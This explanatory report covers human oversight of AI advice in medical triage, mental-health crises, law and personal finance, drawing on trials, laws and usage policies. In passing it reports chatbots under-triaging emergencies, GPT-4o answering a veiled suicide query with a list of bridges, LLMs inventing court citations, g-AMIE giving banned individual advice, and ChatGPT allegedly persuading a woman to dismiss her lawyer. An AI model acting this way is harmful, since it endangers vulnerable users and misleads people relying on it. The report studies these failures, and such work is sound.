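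The person with the headache can, however, check whether a severe headache that comes on within seconds needs emergency care. They can confirm on a health service's page that it does, and they know how quickly the pain began. A triage chatbot would therefore do better to link its advice to a list of warning signs than to a page about the diagnosis it ranks as most likely. The link would have to be prominent, because someone who already believes they have a migraine has little reason to look for it.

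## When should the system hand the decision to a human?

A chatbot should pass a case to a human when doing so prevents more harm than it causes through delay, expense and needless visits. A handover works only if the chatbot detects that the case needs a human, the user acts on it, and someone competent is available in time. In tests, chatbots detected most psychiatric emergencies, but one product's suicide alerts appeared less reliably when the danger was greater. Systems that leave the final decision to a professional have saved doctors time and improved medical notes, but the main trials have not shown that patients' health improved.

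### Ways to hand over a decision

Escalation can mean anything from a line of text to a doctor who approves every reply.

| Form | What the system does | What the person must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency message | Tells them to call an ambulance now | Believe the message and make the call |
| Crisis line | Shows a number for people with suicidal thoughts | Ring or text a stranger |
| Referral | Recommends a doctor, and may help with booking | Get an appointment and go |
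| Refusal to give individual advice | Explains headaches in general but won't assess this one | Find someone who will |
| Professional approval | Collects the history and sends it to a doctor, who decides what to advise | Wait for the reply |

Professional approval is the only form that automatically shows the case to another human. The other forms rely on the person with the headache to contact someone. Refusal is the weakest of these because it prevents wrong advice from the chatbot without supplying better advice. Someone who can't reach a doctor may rely on a hunch or try a different chatbot.

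### A rule for handing over

Let *p*ₐ be the probability that the person makes the wrong decision with only the chatbot's advice, and *p*ₕ the probability if a human takes over. Let *H* be the average harm of a wrong decision and *C* the cost of the handover, including staff time, delay and worry. Without a handover, the expected harm is *p*ₐ·*H*. With one, the expected total is *p*ₕ·*H* + *C*. The system should therefore hand over if

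(*p*ₐ − *p*ₕ) · *H* > *C*

A high error rate alone does not justify a handover. If the human would make the same mistakes, *p*ₐ − *p*ₕ is zero and the handover adds work without reducing errors.

The table applies the rule to two headaches, using invented figures. A wrong decision counts as 1,000 units of harm, and a phone call with a nurse counts as 1. With the chatbot alone, the risk of a wrong decision is 2% for an ordinary headache and 20% for one that came on within seconds.

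| Handover | Errors prevented | Cost | Expected total, ordinary headache | Expected total, sudden headache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | 20 | 200 |
| Nurse rings back tomorrow | 5% | 1 | 20 | 191 |
| Nurse answers within minutes | 75% | 1 | 6 | 51 |
| Emergency department | 95% | 20 | 21 | 30 |

For an ordinary headache, a prompt call with a nurse is best, and sending everyone to hospital is slightly worse than no handover at all. Hospital is best for a sudden headache. A nurse who rings back tomorrow costs as much as one who answers now but prevents hardly any harm. A system therefore needs several kinds of handover, and it must check how fast the pain came on before choosing between them.

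Developers also have to estimate *p*ₐ for each case, and a model's stated confidence may not help. In the psychiatric test by Weilnhammer and colleagues, chatbots reported high confidence in 95.6% of cases, including all 23 emergencies for which they recommended care that was not urgent enough. A fixed list of warning signs that always trigger a handover would not depend on the model's stated confidence.

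### Why most alerts can be false alarms

Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 conversations, of which 100 are about emergencies. Its detector flags 95% of the emergencies (a sensitivity of 95%) and wrongly flags 10% of the other conversations (a specificity of 90%).

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| No emergency | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,085 | 8,915 | 10,000 |

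Only 95 of the 1,085 alerts, about 9%, are for real emergencies. The detector wrongly flags a small share of harmless conversations, but there are 99 harmless conversations for every emergency.

Whether such a detector is useful depends on what happens after an alert. Suppose again that a missed emergency does ten units of harm and a needless trip to hospital does one, and that nobody with an emergency would have gone to hospital unless alerted. If everyone with an alert went straight to hospital, the detector would prevent 950 units of harm and cause 990.

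A nurse could speak to all 1,085 people first. If the nurse's judgement had the same sensitivity and specificity as the detector, about 90 people with emergencies and 99 without would go to hospital. This would prevent about 900 units of harm but cause 99 needless trips, so the calls would be worthwhile if each cost less than about 0.7 units. The nurse would also miss about five emergencies that the detector had caught, and could miss more if both tend to miss the same cases, for example when the person never mentions how the pain began.

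The rarer an emergency is, the larger the share of alerts that are false alarms. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, as Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues report in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025). At that rate, for every 10,000 users, the same detector would flag about 14 people in crisis and nearly 1,000 others, so only 1.4% of its alerts would be real. With 800 million weekly users, it would flag about 80 million people a week, more than any crisis service could call. A chatbot can easily show that many people a phone number, but a system that connects them to a human needs a detector that raises far fewer false alarms.

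### Do chatbots recognise a crisis?

OpenAI designed ChatGPT Health to direct users at high risk to 988, the American crisis line. In tests at Mount Sinai, these alerts appeared more reliably in lower-risk cases than when someone described how they intended to hurt themselves. A specific plan signals more immediate danger, so the detector ranked the cases in the wrong order. Making it more sensitive would not correct that order, and could add many false alarms before it caught the most dangerous cases.

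The 15 chatbots that Weilnhammer and colleagues tested did better at recognising emergencies. Of 415 replies to messages about psychiatric emergencies, 23 (5.5%) recommended care that was not urgent enough, though the true rate could plausibly be between 1.8% and 15.9%. All 23 advised an assessment within 24–48 hours. These replies often noted that the person was deteriorating badly, but said the case could wait because there was no active suicidal intent, current violence or other classic sign of an emergency. A detector that checks only for suicidal statements would probably miss the same people.

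The chatbots also recommended immediate assessment in 47.6% of cases that could have waited a day or two. Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to recommend overly urgent care more often, so part of their success came from being more cautious in general.

These messages were much easier to judge than most real ones. They had a median length of 564 words, and each contained every fact needed to choose the right level of care. People in distress may only hint at what they mean. Ajmani and colleagues describe a test in which someone mentioned losing their job and then asked about tall bridges in New York, and GPT-4o replied with a list.

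A chatbot made for mental health is not necessarily safer. Scienceline (2026) describes a study that graded 29 chatbots, 24 of them intended for mental health care, on whether and how they intervened when sent suicidal messages, for instance by suggesting a crisis line. The study found that the mental-health chatbots responded inadequately.

### Do people act on a referral?

Many people do not follow a system's referral to human help. Crisis lines reduce the immediate risk for people who call, according to research that Ajmani and colleagues cite, but few people call when the number appears without context. Among surveyed users of the Symptomate chat who were told to call an ambulance, only about one in nine planned to do so.

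Some people use a chatbot because they can't or don't want to contact a human. Ajmani and colleagues collected written accounts from 53 American adults who had turned to AI in a mental health crisis. Common reasons among them were a lack of access to professionals and a fear of burdening others. The researchers recruited participants through a mental health charity's website and newsletter, so the accounts do not show how common each reason is among people who use AI this way in general. But they suggest why giving people only a phone number may fail, since it sends them back to the kind of help they couldn't get or had avoided.

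Fear of what happens after the call is another obstacle. In an American survey, *Understanding Factors Associated with 911 and 988 Use in Mental Health Crises*, only 22.2% of respondents had heard of 988. After reading basic information about it, 71.5% said they would be willing to use it, but 87.1% had at least one concern, such as police involvement, forced hospitalisation or fees. People with suicidal thoughts were much less willing than others to use it.

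A chatbot could explain what happens during a call, respond to the person's worry and keep talking with them while they decide. Ajmani and colleagues also interviewed 16 mental health experts, who considered human contact essential in a crisis. The researchers conclude that a chatbot should prepare the person to take a helpful step, such as contacting someone, while calming any intention to do harm. Their study did not test whether chatbots can do this.

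Low uptake limits how much a handover can achieve. Suppose only a quarter of people follow a referral, and the burden arises only when they do. The benefit and the burden both fall by three quarters, so the referral is still justified under the rule, but most of the preventable harm remains. Having a nurse ring the person would help, but it could also discourage people from telling the chatbot the truth if they fear that the call will bring the police.

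### Chatbots that report to a doctor

One way to avoid relying on the person to act is to use the chatbot when they are already due to see a professional. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested this with PreA, a chatbot that interviews people before a hospital appointment. Before seeing the patient, the specialist reads PreA's report, which lists possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The trial involved 111 specialists and 2,069 participants at two hospitals in western China. Most participants were patients, and the rest were relatives or carers. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use PreA alone, with help from staff or not at all.

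Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes when people had used PreA alone and 4.41 minutes when they had not used it. Help from staff made no significant difference. Patients found it easier to communicate with their doctor after using PreA (3.99 against 3.44 on a five-point scale), and doctors rated the reports much more helpful for coordinating care (3.69 against 1.73).

The doctors' ratings are less impressive than they look. Basu (2026) points out in *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions* that the comparison report contained only the patient's age and sex, so almost any proper report would have seemed more useful. Patients also spent about 3.5 minutes with PreA to save the doctor less than 1.3 minutes, which moves work from doctors to patients. The trial did not check the diagnoses against a reliable standard or measure harm to patients,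 so it cannot show whether the shorter consultations were as safe.

Specialists spent an average of 15 seconds reading each report, too little time to check it in detail, although they could also question the patient. To see whether doctors were copying the AI, the researchers tested whether software could tell the notes of doctors who had received PreA's reports from those of doctors who had not. It did little better than chance. Basu regards this as weaker evidence than a direct record of when doctors accepted, changed or rejected PreA's suggestions.

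PreA's users were laypeople, but all were about to see a specialist, so the trial provides little evidence about people at home deciding whether to seek care.

### A doctor who approves every answer

Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a stricter arrangement. Their system, a version of Google's AMIE called g-AMIE, interviews the patient but leaves all individual advice to a doctor:

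1. g-AMIE asks about the problem, forms a list of possible diagnoses and asks further questions to narrow it down.
2. A separate part of the system checks every reply for individual medical advice and rewrites the reply if it finds any.
3. g-AMIE summarises the conversation and asks the patient to correct mistakes.
4. It drafts a medical note and a message to the patient.
5. A doctor reads these alongside the transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or arranges a follow-up consultation.

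The researchers tested this on 60 invented cases, with actors playing the patients. For comparison, a group of early-career doctors and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants conducted the same interviews under the same ban on advice. More experienced doctors then reviewed all the cases without knowing who had conducted each interview.

| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
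|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Top diagnosis was right, as scored by an AI | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |

g-AMIE gave individual advice in one in ten consultations, even with a separate check on every reply. It asked about only 64.2% of the warning signs that examiners considered important, though both human groups asked about fewer.

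Judging by the percentages, the reviewers' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnosis in 4 of the 60 cases and made it worse in 13. Independent doctors approved of the reviewer's decision in only half of g-AMIE's cases. When they disapproved, it was most often because the reviewer had not edited the note appropriately.

Review may still be useful. One common edit was to add advice to seek more urgent care, and one such correction could matter more than several small mistakes in a list of diagnoses. Sixty cases are too few to show how often review prevents a serious error. The reviewers were also using an unfamiliar procedure, and Vedadi and colleagues think the study probably underestimates what clinicians can do.

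Reviewing a case took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study, but having a doctor approve every answer still requires a lot of doctors' time. Patients also have to wait for the approval, and someone with a bleed around the brain may not have time for that. A service of this kind would need to tell people with warning signs to call an ambulance immediately, before a doctor reviews the case.

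### What Kenyan clinics learned about alerts

The roles are reversed in clinics run by Penda Health in Kenya, where a clinician makes the decisions and an AI raises alerts. The users are clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a year's internship, so the results are only indirect evidence about laypeople. But they show what can happen after a system raises an alert.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, a system that uses GPT-4o to check the clinician's notes at each stage of a visit. A green tick means it found no concerns. A yellow bell means it has advice that the clinician can choose to open. A red alert covers the screen, and the clinician must acknowledge it before continuing.

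Penda had to adjust both the threshold and the timing of its alerts. Early versions raised too many red alerts about missing details in the patient's history. Penda also considered checking the notes only when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. A warning to a layperson has the same problem if it arrives after they have decided to go to bed.

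The study covered 39,849 visits, and Penda randomly chose which clinicians had access to the system. Independent doctors who read a sample of the notes judged that clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Eight days after their visits, 3.8% of these clinicians' patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, but chance could explain that difference. OpenAI funded the study and helped to analyse it.

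The alerts had little effect on their own. At first, 35–40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, about the same as among clinicians who never saw the alerts. Penda then made the system more reliable, coached clinicians and showed them how their record compared with their colleagues'. The share of visits with unresolved red alerts fell to 20%, while it stayed at 40% among clinicians who didn't see the alerts.

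In a later trial without the incentives, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but this difference could be due to chance. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

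A panel of Kenyan doctors also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and judged 91.8% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. But clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%. The panel thought the clinician's response was justified in just 28.4% of cases.

False alarms therefore cannot explain most of the ignored advice. The alerts were far more accurate than the 9% in the emergency example, probably because gaps and mistakes in busy clinics' notes are much more common than emergencies in chatbot conversations. A human who makes the final decision can also reject good advice, so a service has to measure how often that happens.

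### When the human is absent, slow or inattentive

Many people have no professional to turn to. Ajmani and colleagues cite a figure that half of American adults who need mental health services receive no treatment. For them, "see a professional" may be correct advice that they cannot follow. If no human is available in time, the chatbot should, under the handover rule, give the best advice it can and say clearly when to call an ambulance.

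Where services exist, people may still need help to reach them. Luo and Lu (2026), in *Nurse-led digital triage and health literacy navigation*, propose that nurses take over after an AI has assessed how urgent a patient's case is. The nurse would explain what the result means for the patient, correct it if necessary and help with appointments, transport and insurance. One objection is that nurses are already overworked. Luo and Lu reply that AI can take over routine questions and paperwork, but they accept that the plan fails if services simply add the new work to the old. The role is still a proposal, and they call for pilot studies to measure nurses' time and workload.

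They also warn that nurses could end up merely confirming the software's decisions. High approval rates alone don't show that this is happening, because reviewers should approve good drafts. A service could test its reviewers by adding drafts with known mistakes and counting how many they catch, as long as none of these drafts reached a patient.

It would also need to count the good drafts that reviewers spoil. Suppose 5% of drafts are wrong, and reviewers correct half of these but introduce a mistake into 2% of the good ones. They remove 2.5 percentage points of error and add 1.9, so the error rate falls only to 4.4%. If fewer than about 4% of drafts were wrong, having the same reviewers check every draft would increase the error rate. A service with a very accurate model might do better if doctors reviewed only the most dangerous or doubtful cases, provided it can identify them.

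Unneeded visits burden health services, and Weilnhammer and colleagues note that over-triage may also make people trust a chatbot's advice less. Someone a chatbot has sent to hospital for three harmless headaches may stay at home with a fourth, even if that one is serious. Having a nurse check before anyone travels would prevent many of these visits, but only if the nurse has the authority to tell people they can stay at home.

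### What the law requires

Laws on companion chatbots focus on suicide and self-harm. California's Senate Bill 243 bars operators from offering a companion chatbot unless they have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. New York's law also requires a protocol for detecting such thoughts and referring users to crisis services. Neither law requires a chatbot to respond to physical emergencies such as a sudden headache.

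From July 2027, chatbot operators in California must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. That number will be hard to interpret, because it could rise if detectors caught more people in crisis or raised more false alarms. The law does not require operators to report how many people contacted the service or how many crises the chatbot missed.

Illinois has gone further for therapy. Since August 2025, state law has barred AI from making independent therapeutic decisions or conducting therapy with clients. A licensed professional must review and approve any treatment plan AI produces.

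Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that humans can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. High-risk systems include those for triaging emergency patients, as well as many medical devices that use AI. A general chatbot may fall outside these categories if its provider does not intend it for medical use, even though people ask it medical questions.

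The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed these duties to December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as emergency triage, and to August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws regulate, such as medical devices. Organisations that use high-risk systems will also have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But the Act does not set a minimum time for reviewing a case or say how many of the system's mistakes a reviewer should be able to catch.

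## What is known about these safeguards in law and personal finance?

Law and personal finance had safeguards for laypeople long before chatbots, but researchers have seldom tested them with AI advice. The largest experiments come from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK. In one, people made worse choices of savings account with a scripted chatbot than with an ordinary question-and-answer page. In another, fuller explanations of credit decisions made people more confident but worse at spotting mistakes. The main legal experiments measured whether people would follow AI advice, but not whether they could tell when it was wrong.

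### How these fields differ from triage

A bad financial decision can look fine for decades, whereas someone who stays at home with a bleed around the brain will probably find out within hours or days that this was a mistake. Suppose a chatbot persuades someone to move a £50,000 pension from a fund that grows by 5% a year to one that grows by 4% because its charges are higher. After a month they have lost about £40, which they are unlikely to notice. After 25 years they have lost about £36,000.

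The right answer also depends more on where people live and on their circumstances than it does in medicine. A severe headache that comes on within seconds is an emergency everywhere, but the time a tenant has to respond to an eviction notice varies with the country or state and the type of tenancy. A chatbot can give the deadline for a different place or type of tenancy, and nothing in the reply will look wrong.

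Giving individual advice often requires a licence. In the UK, a firm generally needs the FCA's authorisation to recommend a particular investment to someone, and American states bar people without a licence from practising law. In England, by contrast, anyone may give most kinds of legal advice, but the law restricts who can conduct a court case for someone else. Licensing gives clients a professional they can hold responsible. It also encourages unlicensed services to offer only general information, which leaves laypeople to work out how it applies to them.

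### Would people follow a chatbot's legal advice?

In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) compared people's reactions to legal advice from GPT-4o and from lawyers. They wrote 18 questions about British traffic, planning and property law, inspired by real ones from an online forum, and got a short answer to each from both the model and a specialist lawyer. Laypeople in the UK then rated, from 1 to 9, how strongly they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice.

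| | AI advice | Lawyer's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Source hidden (50 people) | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| Source hidden, repeated with 78 new people | 7.08 | 6.82 |
| Source stated (50 people) | 7.42 | 7.30 |

In both experiments, when the source was hidden, people were more willing to act on the AI's advice than on the lawyers'. When the source was stated, the difference was small enough to be due to chance, mainly because the lawyers' ratings were higher than when it was hidden. The AI's ratings were no lower with the label than without it, which gives little support to the idea that disclosing AI authorship makes people more careful.

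In a third experiment, 110 people judged whether an AI or a lawyer had written each answer. Given one answer of each kind, their ratings would have correctly identified the lawyer's about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The AI's answers were shorter but scored as harder to read, and Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people may have mistaken complexity for quality.

The researchers didn't check whether the advice was accurate, so a preference for the AI isn't necessarily over-reliance. In one example, someone building a metal fence said the council had refused planning permission and insisted on plain timber. GPT-4o advised complying with the council. The lawyer said that a fence within certain height limits needs no permission, whatever its colour or material, unless the property is listed or in a place such as a conservation area. If the lawyer was right, someone who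 followed the AI's advice might give up the fence without ever learning that they were entitled to build it.

Schneiders and colleagues cite workshops with legal professionals that led to a proposal that LLMs should state facts about the law but not advise users on their own situations. This could prevent some bad advice, but users would still have to find out which rules applied to them.

### When invented cases reach a court

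LLMs sometimes invent court decisions or misstate what real ones say. In *NCR v KKB*, a July 2025 case in Alberta, a person without a lawyer relied on fabricated citations. The court disregarded them and did not order the person to pay costs, according to a database of such cases kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris. The database lists the use of AI as "implied", so the evidence for it may have been indirect.

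Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* used the same database and reported that American courts had imposed financial penalties for this mistake on at least 24 people without lawyers since the second half of 2023.

According to the software vendor Vaquill, the database listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States. An earlier Bloomberg Government article, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, put the total at about 712 and reported that about 90% of the decisions were written in 2025. When the total was just over 1,400, about three in five cases involved people representing themselves, according to DK Law's *AI Is Killing Court Cases Across America*. Law360 Canada described a separate Canadian search that found 111 decisions mentioning fictitious cases, 87 of them involving people representing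 themselves.

These counts don't measure how often AI misleads litigants, because nobody knows how many people used AI and filed accurate documents. They also leave out every false citation that both the judge and the other side missed. Part of the increase may come from courts checking more carefully.

Having a lawyer does not always protect people from AI errors. Stanford CIS examined 114 cases in which lawyers had filed AI-invented material and found that the lawyers were overwhelmingly from solo practices or small firms. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research by Magesh and colleagues in which even legal research tools that search for sources before answering produced false or misleading information 17–33% of the time.

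Many people use AI in court because they can't afford a lawyer, as Canadian Lawyer's *GenAI is changing how self-represented parties engage with Canada’s courts* describes. A safeguard that stops them from using it could leave them with no help. A fair test would compare filings by people who used AI with filings by people who had only the court's forms and guidance.

### Do certification and disclosure rules help?

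Some courts require people to disclose their use of AI or to certify that their documents are accurate. Marc Treadwell, a federal judge in Georgia, has ordered people who bring cases without a lawyer to do both, according to DK Law. UNC Law Library describes a 2026 change to court rules that requires people to verify in their filings that the legal authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited".

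Disclosure mainly helps the judge, who can decide to check a document more closely. It doesn't correct the document, and Law360 Canada notes that it doesn't verify it either. Certification requires the person filing to do the checking. A layperson can often check whether a case exists by searching a free legal database, but it is much harder to tell whether the case supports their argument or whether a later decision has overturned it. Certification is therefore more likely to catch invented cases than misused real ones.

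Courts already use both kinds of rule, but no published study appears to have measured whether they reduce false citations. The number of cases is growing, but more people are also using AI, so the growth doesn't prove that the rules have failed. A court could find out by checking random samples of filings from before and after a rule took effect. It could also have its filing system look up every citation, which wouldn't depend on laypeople knowing how to check.

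### Older safeguards that ask questions or make people wait

A guided interview asks fixed questions in plain language and uses the answers to fill in a court form. American courts and legal-aid organisations build them with software such as A2J Author. A tenant facing eviction might work through one like this:

1. The software asks where the tenant lives, what notice they received and when it arrived.
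2. It selects the right form and skips questions that don't apply.
3. It asks about possible defences, such as repairs the landlord failed to make.
4. It fills in the form and tells the tenant where and when to file it.

A tenant who fills in a form through a guided interview doesn't need to know that the date of the notice matters, because the software asks for it. Software that only inserts answers into a set form also cannot add a made-up court decision. But a wrong date can still produce a wrong deadline, and the tenant may have a defence that the questions don't cover. Triage systems that follow set guidelines have the same weaknesses. Although guided interviews have been in use for years, there seems to be little trial evidence on how much they reduce errors in the finished forms.

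Suitability questionnaires serve a similar purpose in finance. Under UK and EU rules, before recommending an investment, a firm must ask about the client's knowledge and experience, finances and goals, including how much they could afford to lose. It may recommend only investments that suit the client. A chatbot could ask the same questions, but they protect people less if nobody is responsible for making sure the recommendation fits the answers.

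Cooling-off periods give people time to reconsider, either before or after they commit. British rules introduced in 2023 make first-time buyers of cryptoassets wait at least 24 hours. Customers can cancel many other financial products within 14 days of buying, or 30 days for some pensions and life insurance. Like the waiting designs in the cognitive-forcing experiments, these periods can interrupt a hasty decision but do little to reveal a mistake. In the pension example, the customer would have a month to cancel but might still not notice the loss of about £40.

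No published study appears to have tested suitability questionnaires or cooling-off periods with laypeople acting on a chatbot's advice. The closest evidence is about an older kind of automated advice. In *FCA: Debt management a 'promising domain' for robo-advice*, Bahr describes a randomised online trial with nearly 3,500 people, in which a simple tool significantly improved decisions about repaying debt. Many participants would have paid more for the tool than it saved them. Deciding which debt to repay first is largely arithmetic, so the result may not apply to decisions that depend more on judgement.

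### Choosing a savings account with a chatbot

*Money talks* (Ahmed, Almond and colleagues, 2025) tested AI-written guidance on 9,305 UK adults. Participants imagined that they could save £200 a month, wouldn't need the money for a year and wanted the best interest rate without investing. They had to choose one of four types of account, and the right answer was a regular saver.

One group could read a page of questions and answers written by people. A second group had the same page plus a chatbot, and a third had only the chatbot. The chatbot gave prepared answers to three set questions, and participants could not type their own questions.

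Of the people given only the page, 49% chose the right account. Adding the chatbot made almost no difference, and replacing the page with the chatbot lowered the share by 12 percentage points, to about 37%. The researchers had reviewed the AI's answers for accuracy, so bad advice is unlikely to explain the fall. People given only the chatbot also averaged 83% on questions about the guidance, compared with 85% for those given only the page. As in the Oxford trial, people given accurate text from a model did not reliably make the right decision.

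Low engagement explains part of the result, because people who had only the chatbot and didn't open it saw no guidance. But even those who used it a lot did worse than the groups that had the page. This comparison is less reliable than the main one, because people chose how much to use the chatbot.

The trial shows that fixed questions can fail when they aren't about the person. This chatbot left people to match the guidance to the saver's situation, whereas a guided interview would have asked how much the saver could put aside each month and when they would need the money. The trial doesn't show that chatbots in general are worse than web pages. The two formats differed in wording as well as layout, and Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that a more interactive chatbot could have led to different results.

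People who had seen the chatbot were more likely to say they would use one for financial decisions in future, although it had not helped them choose.

### Explaining why a lender said no

In finance, AI also makes or informs decisions about people, who may then want to challenge them. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, tested whether explanations help. They showed 8,860 UK adults five invented credit applications and paid them for correctly accepting or challenging each decision. Two decisions were right. The other three were refusals that the researchers had classed as mistakes:

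- The lender's data wrongly included a debt-collection account.
- The algorithm relied only on debt-collection accounts and ignored a £180,000 income and low use of existing credit.
- The algorithm failed to consider relevant information, including a £280,000 income.

The simplest explanation listed all the data available to the algorithm, with its sources and the averages for past applicants. The second showed which factors the algorithm had used, how important they were and whether they helped or hurt the application. The third combined parts of both, and the fourth added the exact rule behind the decision. The table shows the share of people who judged each decision correctly. Some figures may be off by a percentage point because of rounding.

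| | Data available | Factors used | Combined | Combined plus rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct approval | 96% | 97% | 97% | 96% |
| Correct refusal | 94% | 95% | 94% | 94% |
| Refusal: wrong data | 92% | 94% | 94% | 92% |
| Refusal: relied on one factor | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Refusal: ignored relevant information | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| Felt confident about challenging a wrong decision | 72% | 78% | 76% | 76% |

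Almost everyone noticed the wrong data, because they could compare it with the applicant's profile. The other two mistakes were in the algorithm's reasoning, and people were less likely to challenge them when given more detail. Belton and colleagues suggest that extra information may make an error harder to notice, or lead people to check whether the algorithm followed its rule instead of whether the rule made sense. Challenges fell sharply after the researchers added the rule, which fits the second explanation.

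If the three kinds of mistake were equally common, about 73% of wrongly refused applicants who saw the simplest explanation would challenge the decision, compared with 61% of those who saw the fullest one. Yet people who saw the fuller explanations felt more confident that they could challenge a wrong decision.

The experiment had no group without an explanation, so it doesn't show that explaining a decision is worse than saying nothing. The researchers also judged whether each decision was a mistake by comparing it with their own prediction of missed payments, whereas a real lender might have other reasons to refuse. The experiment therefore supports a fairly narrow recommendation that applicants should see the data the lender used about them, because this is the part they can check.

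### What people do after getting financial advice from AI

Yonder/FCA's *AI Consumer Research*, an April 2026 survey of 5,026 UK adults with bank accounts, found that 16% used AI for help managing their money. Among people who had used it when shopping for financial products, 62% to 80%, depending on the product, said they had compared its advice with other information, and 14% to 25% said they had followed its suggestion. These figures are self-reported, and some people may have compared sources only briefly.

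Many also misunderstood what protection they had. Only 40% of respondents knew they would have no formal way to complain or seek redress if investment advice from a general-purpose chatbot went wrong. Among people who used AI for personal finance, 41% wrongly believed they could complain to the provider under the usual rules, take the case to the Financial Ombudsman Service, or both, compared with 21% of the whole sample.

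A chatbot could correct this misunderstanding by telling people that they will have no right to compensation if they lose money by following its advice. This warning is more specific than "AI can make mistakes", but nobody appears to have tested whether it changes what people do.

### What company rules say about professional advice

AI companies' rules on individual legal, medical and financial advice mainly govern what customers do with the models. From October 2025, OpenAI's policy barred using its services for "tailored advice that requires a license" without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*.

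The current version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, is worded differently and prohibits "building or offering AI tools" that give others such advice without a professional. This covers a company that launches a divorce-advice chatbot, but apparently not someone who asks ChatGPT about their own divorce. The policy also prohibits automating high-stakes actions in areas such as law, medicine and finance without human review, so an AI agent should not submit a court claim that nobody has checked. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) describes the changes to the high-stakes rules as a clarification.

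Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires a qualified person to review high-risk recommendations, and to be able to change them, before they reach someone who might rely on them, who must also be told that AI was involved. The rule covers diagnosis, triage, personal tax advice, advice on a specific legal matter and recommendations of particular investments. It excludes general information and help understanding advice a professional has already given. A company using Claude could therefore explain eviction law to a tenant without a review, but would need one before telling the tenant how to respond to a particular notice. The policy does not specify how the rule applies when a tenant asks Claude directly.

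The rules do not seem to stop models from answering. After OpenAI changed its usage policies in 2025, the law firm Baker Donelson wrote in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* that people could still ask for legal, medical and financial advice. FindLaw asked ChatGPT for a contract between a writer and an agent, and received one with a recommendation to consult a legal professional. This was one informal check, and a general template may not count as tailored advice. But in the Mount Sinai test, OpenAI's ChatGPT Health recommended levels of care for individual patients with no professional involved.

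It is not known how many outside companies follow the rules. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they monitor use and can suspend customers, but no published audit appears to show how often a qualified person reviews the advice. The requirement is in use but untested, and the trials of doctors reviewing AI drafts give reason to doubt that review would catch every mistake.

Baker Donelson sees OpenAI's 2025 wording as an attempt to limit the company's liability, but courts and lawmakers may not accept that limit. In early 2026, according to Bloomberg Government, an insurer sued OpenAI for practising law without a licence, alleging that ChatGPT had convinced a woman to dismiss her lawyer and reopen a disability settlement. New York legislators were also considering a bill to ban AI tools from giving legal advice and let people sue chatbot owners who broke the ban. Such a law would let people seek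 compensation, but it could also take away the only legal help some of them can afford.
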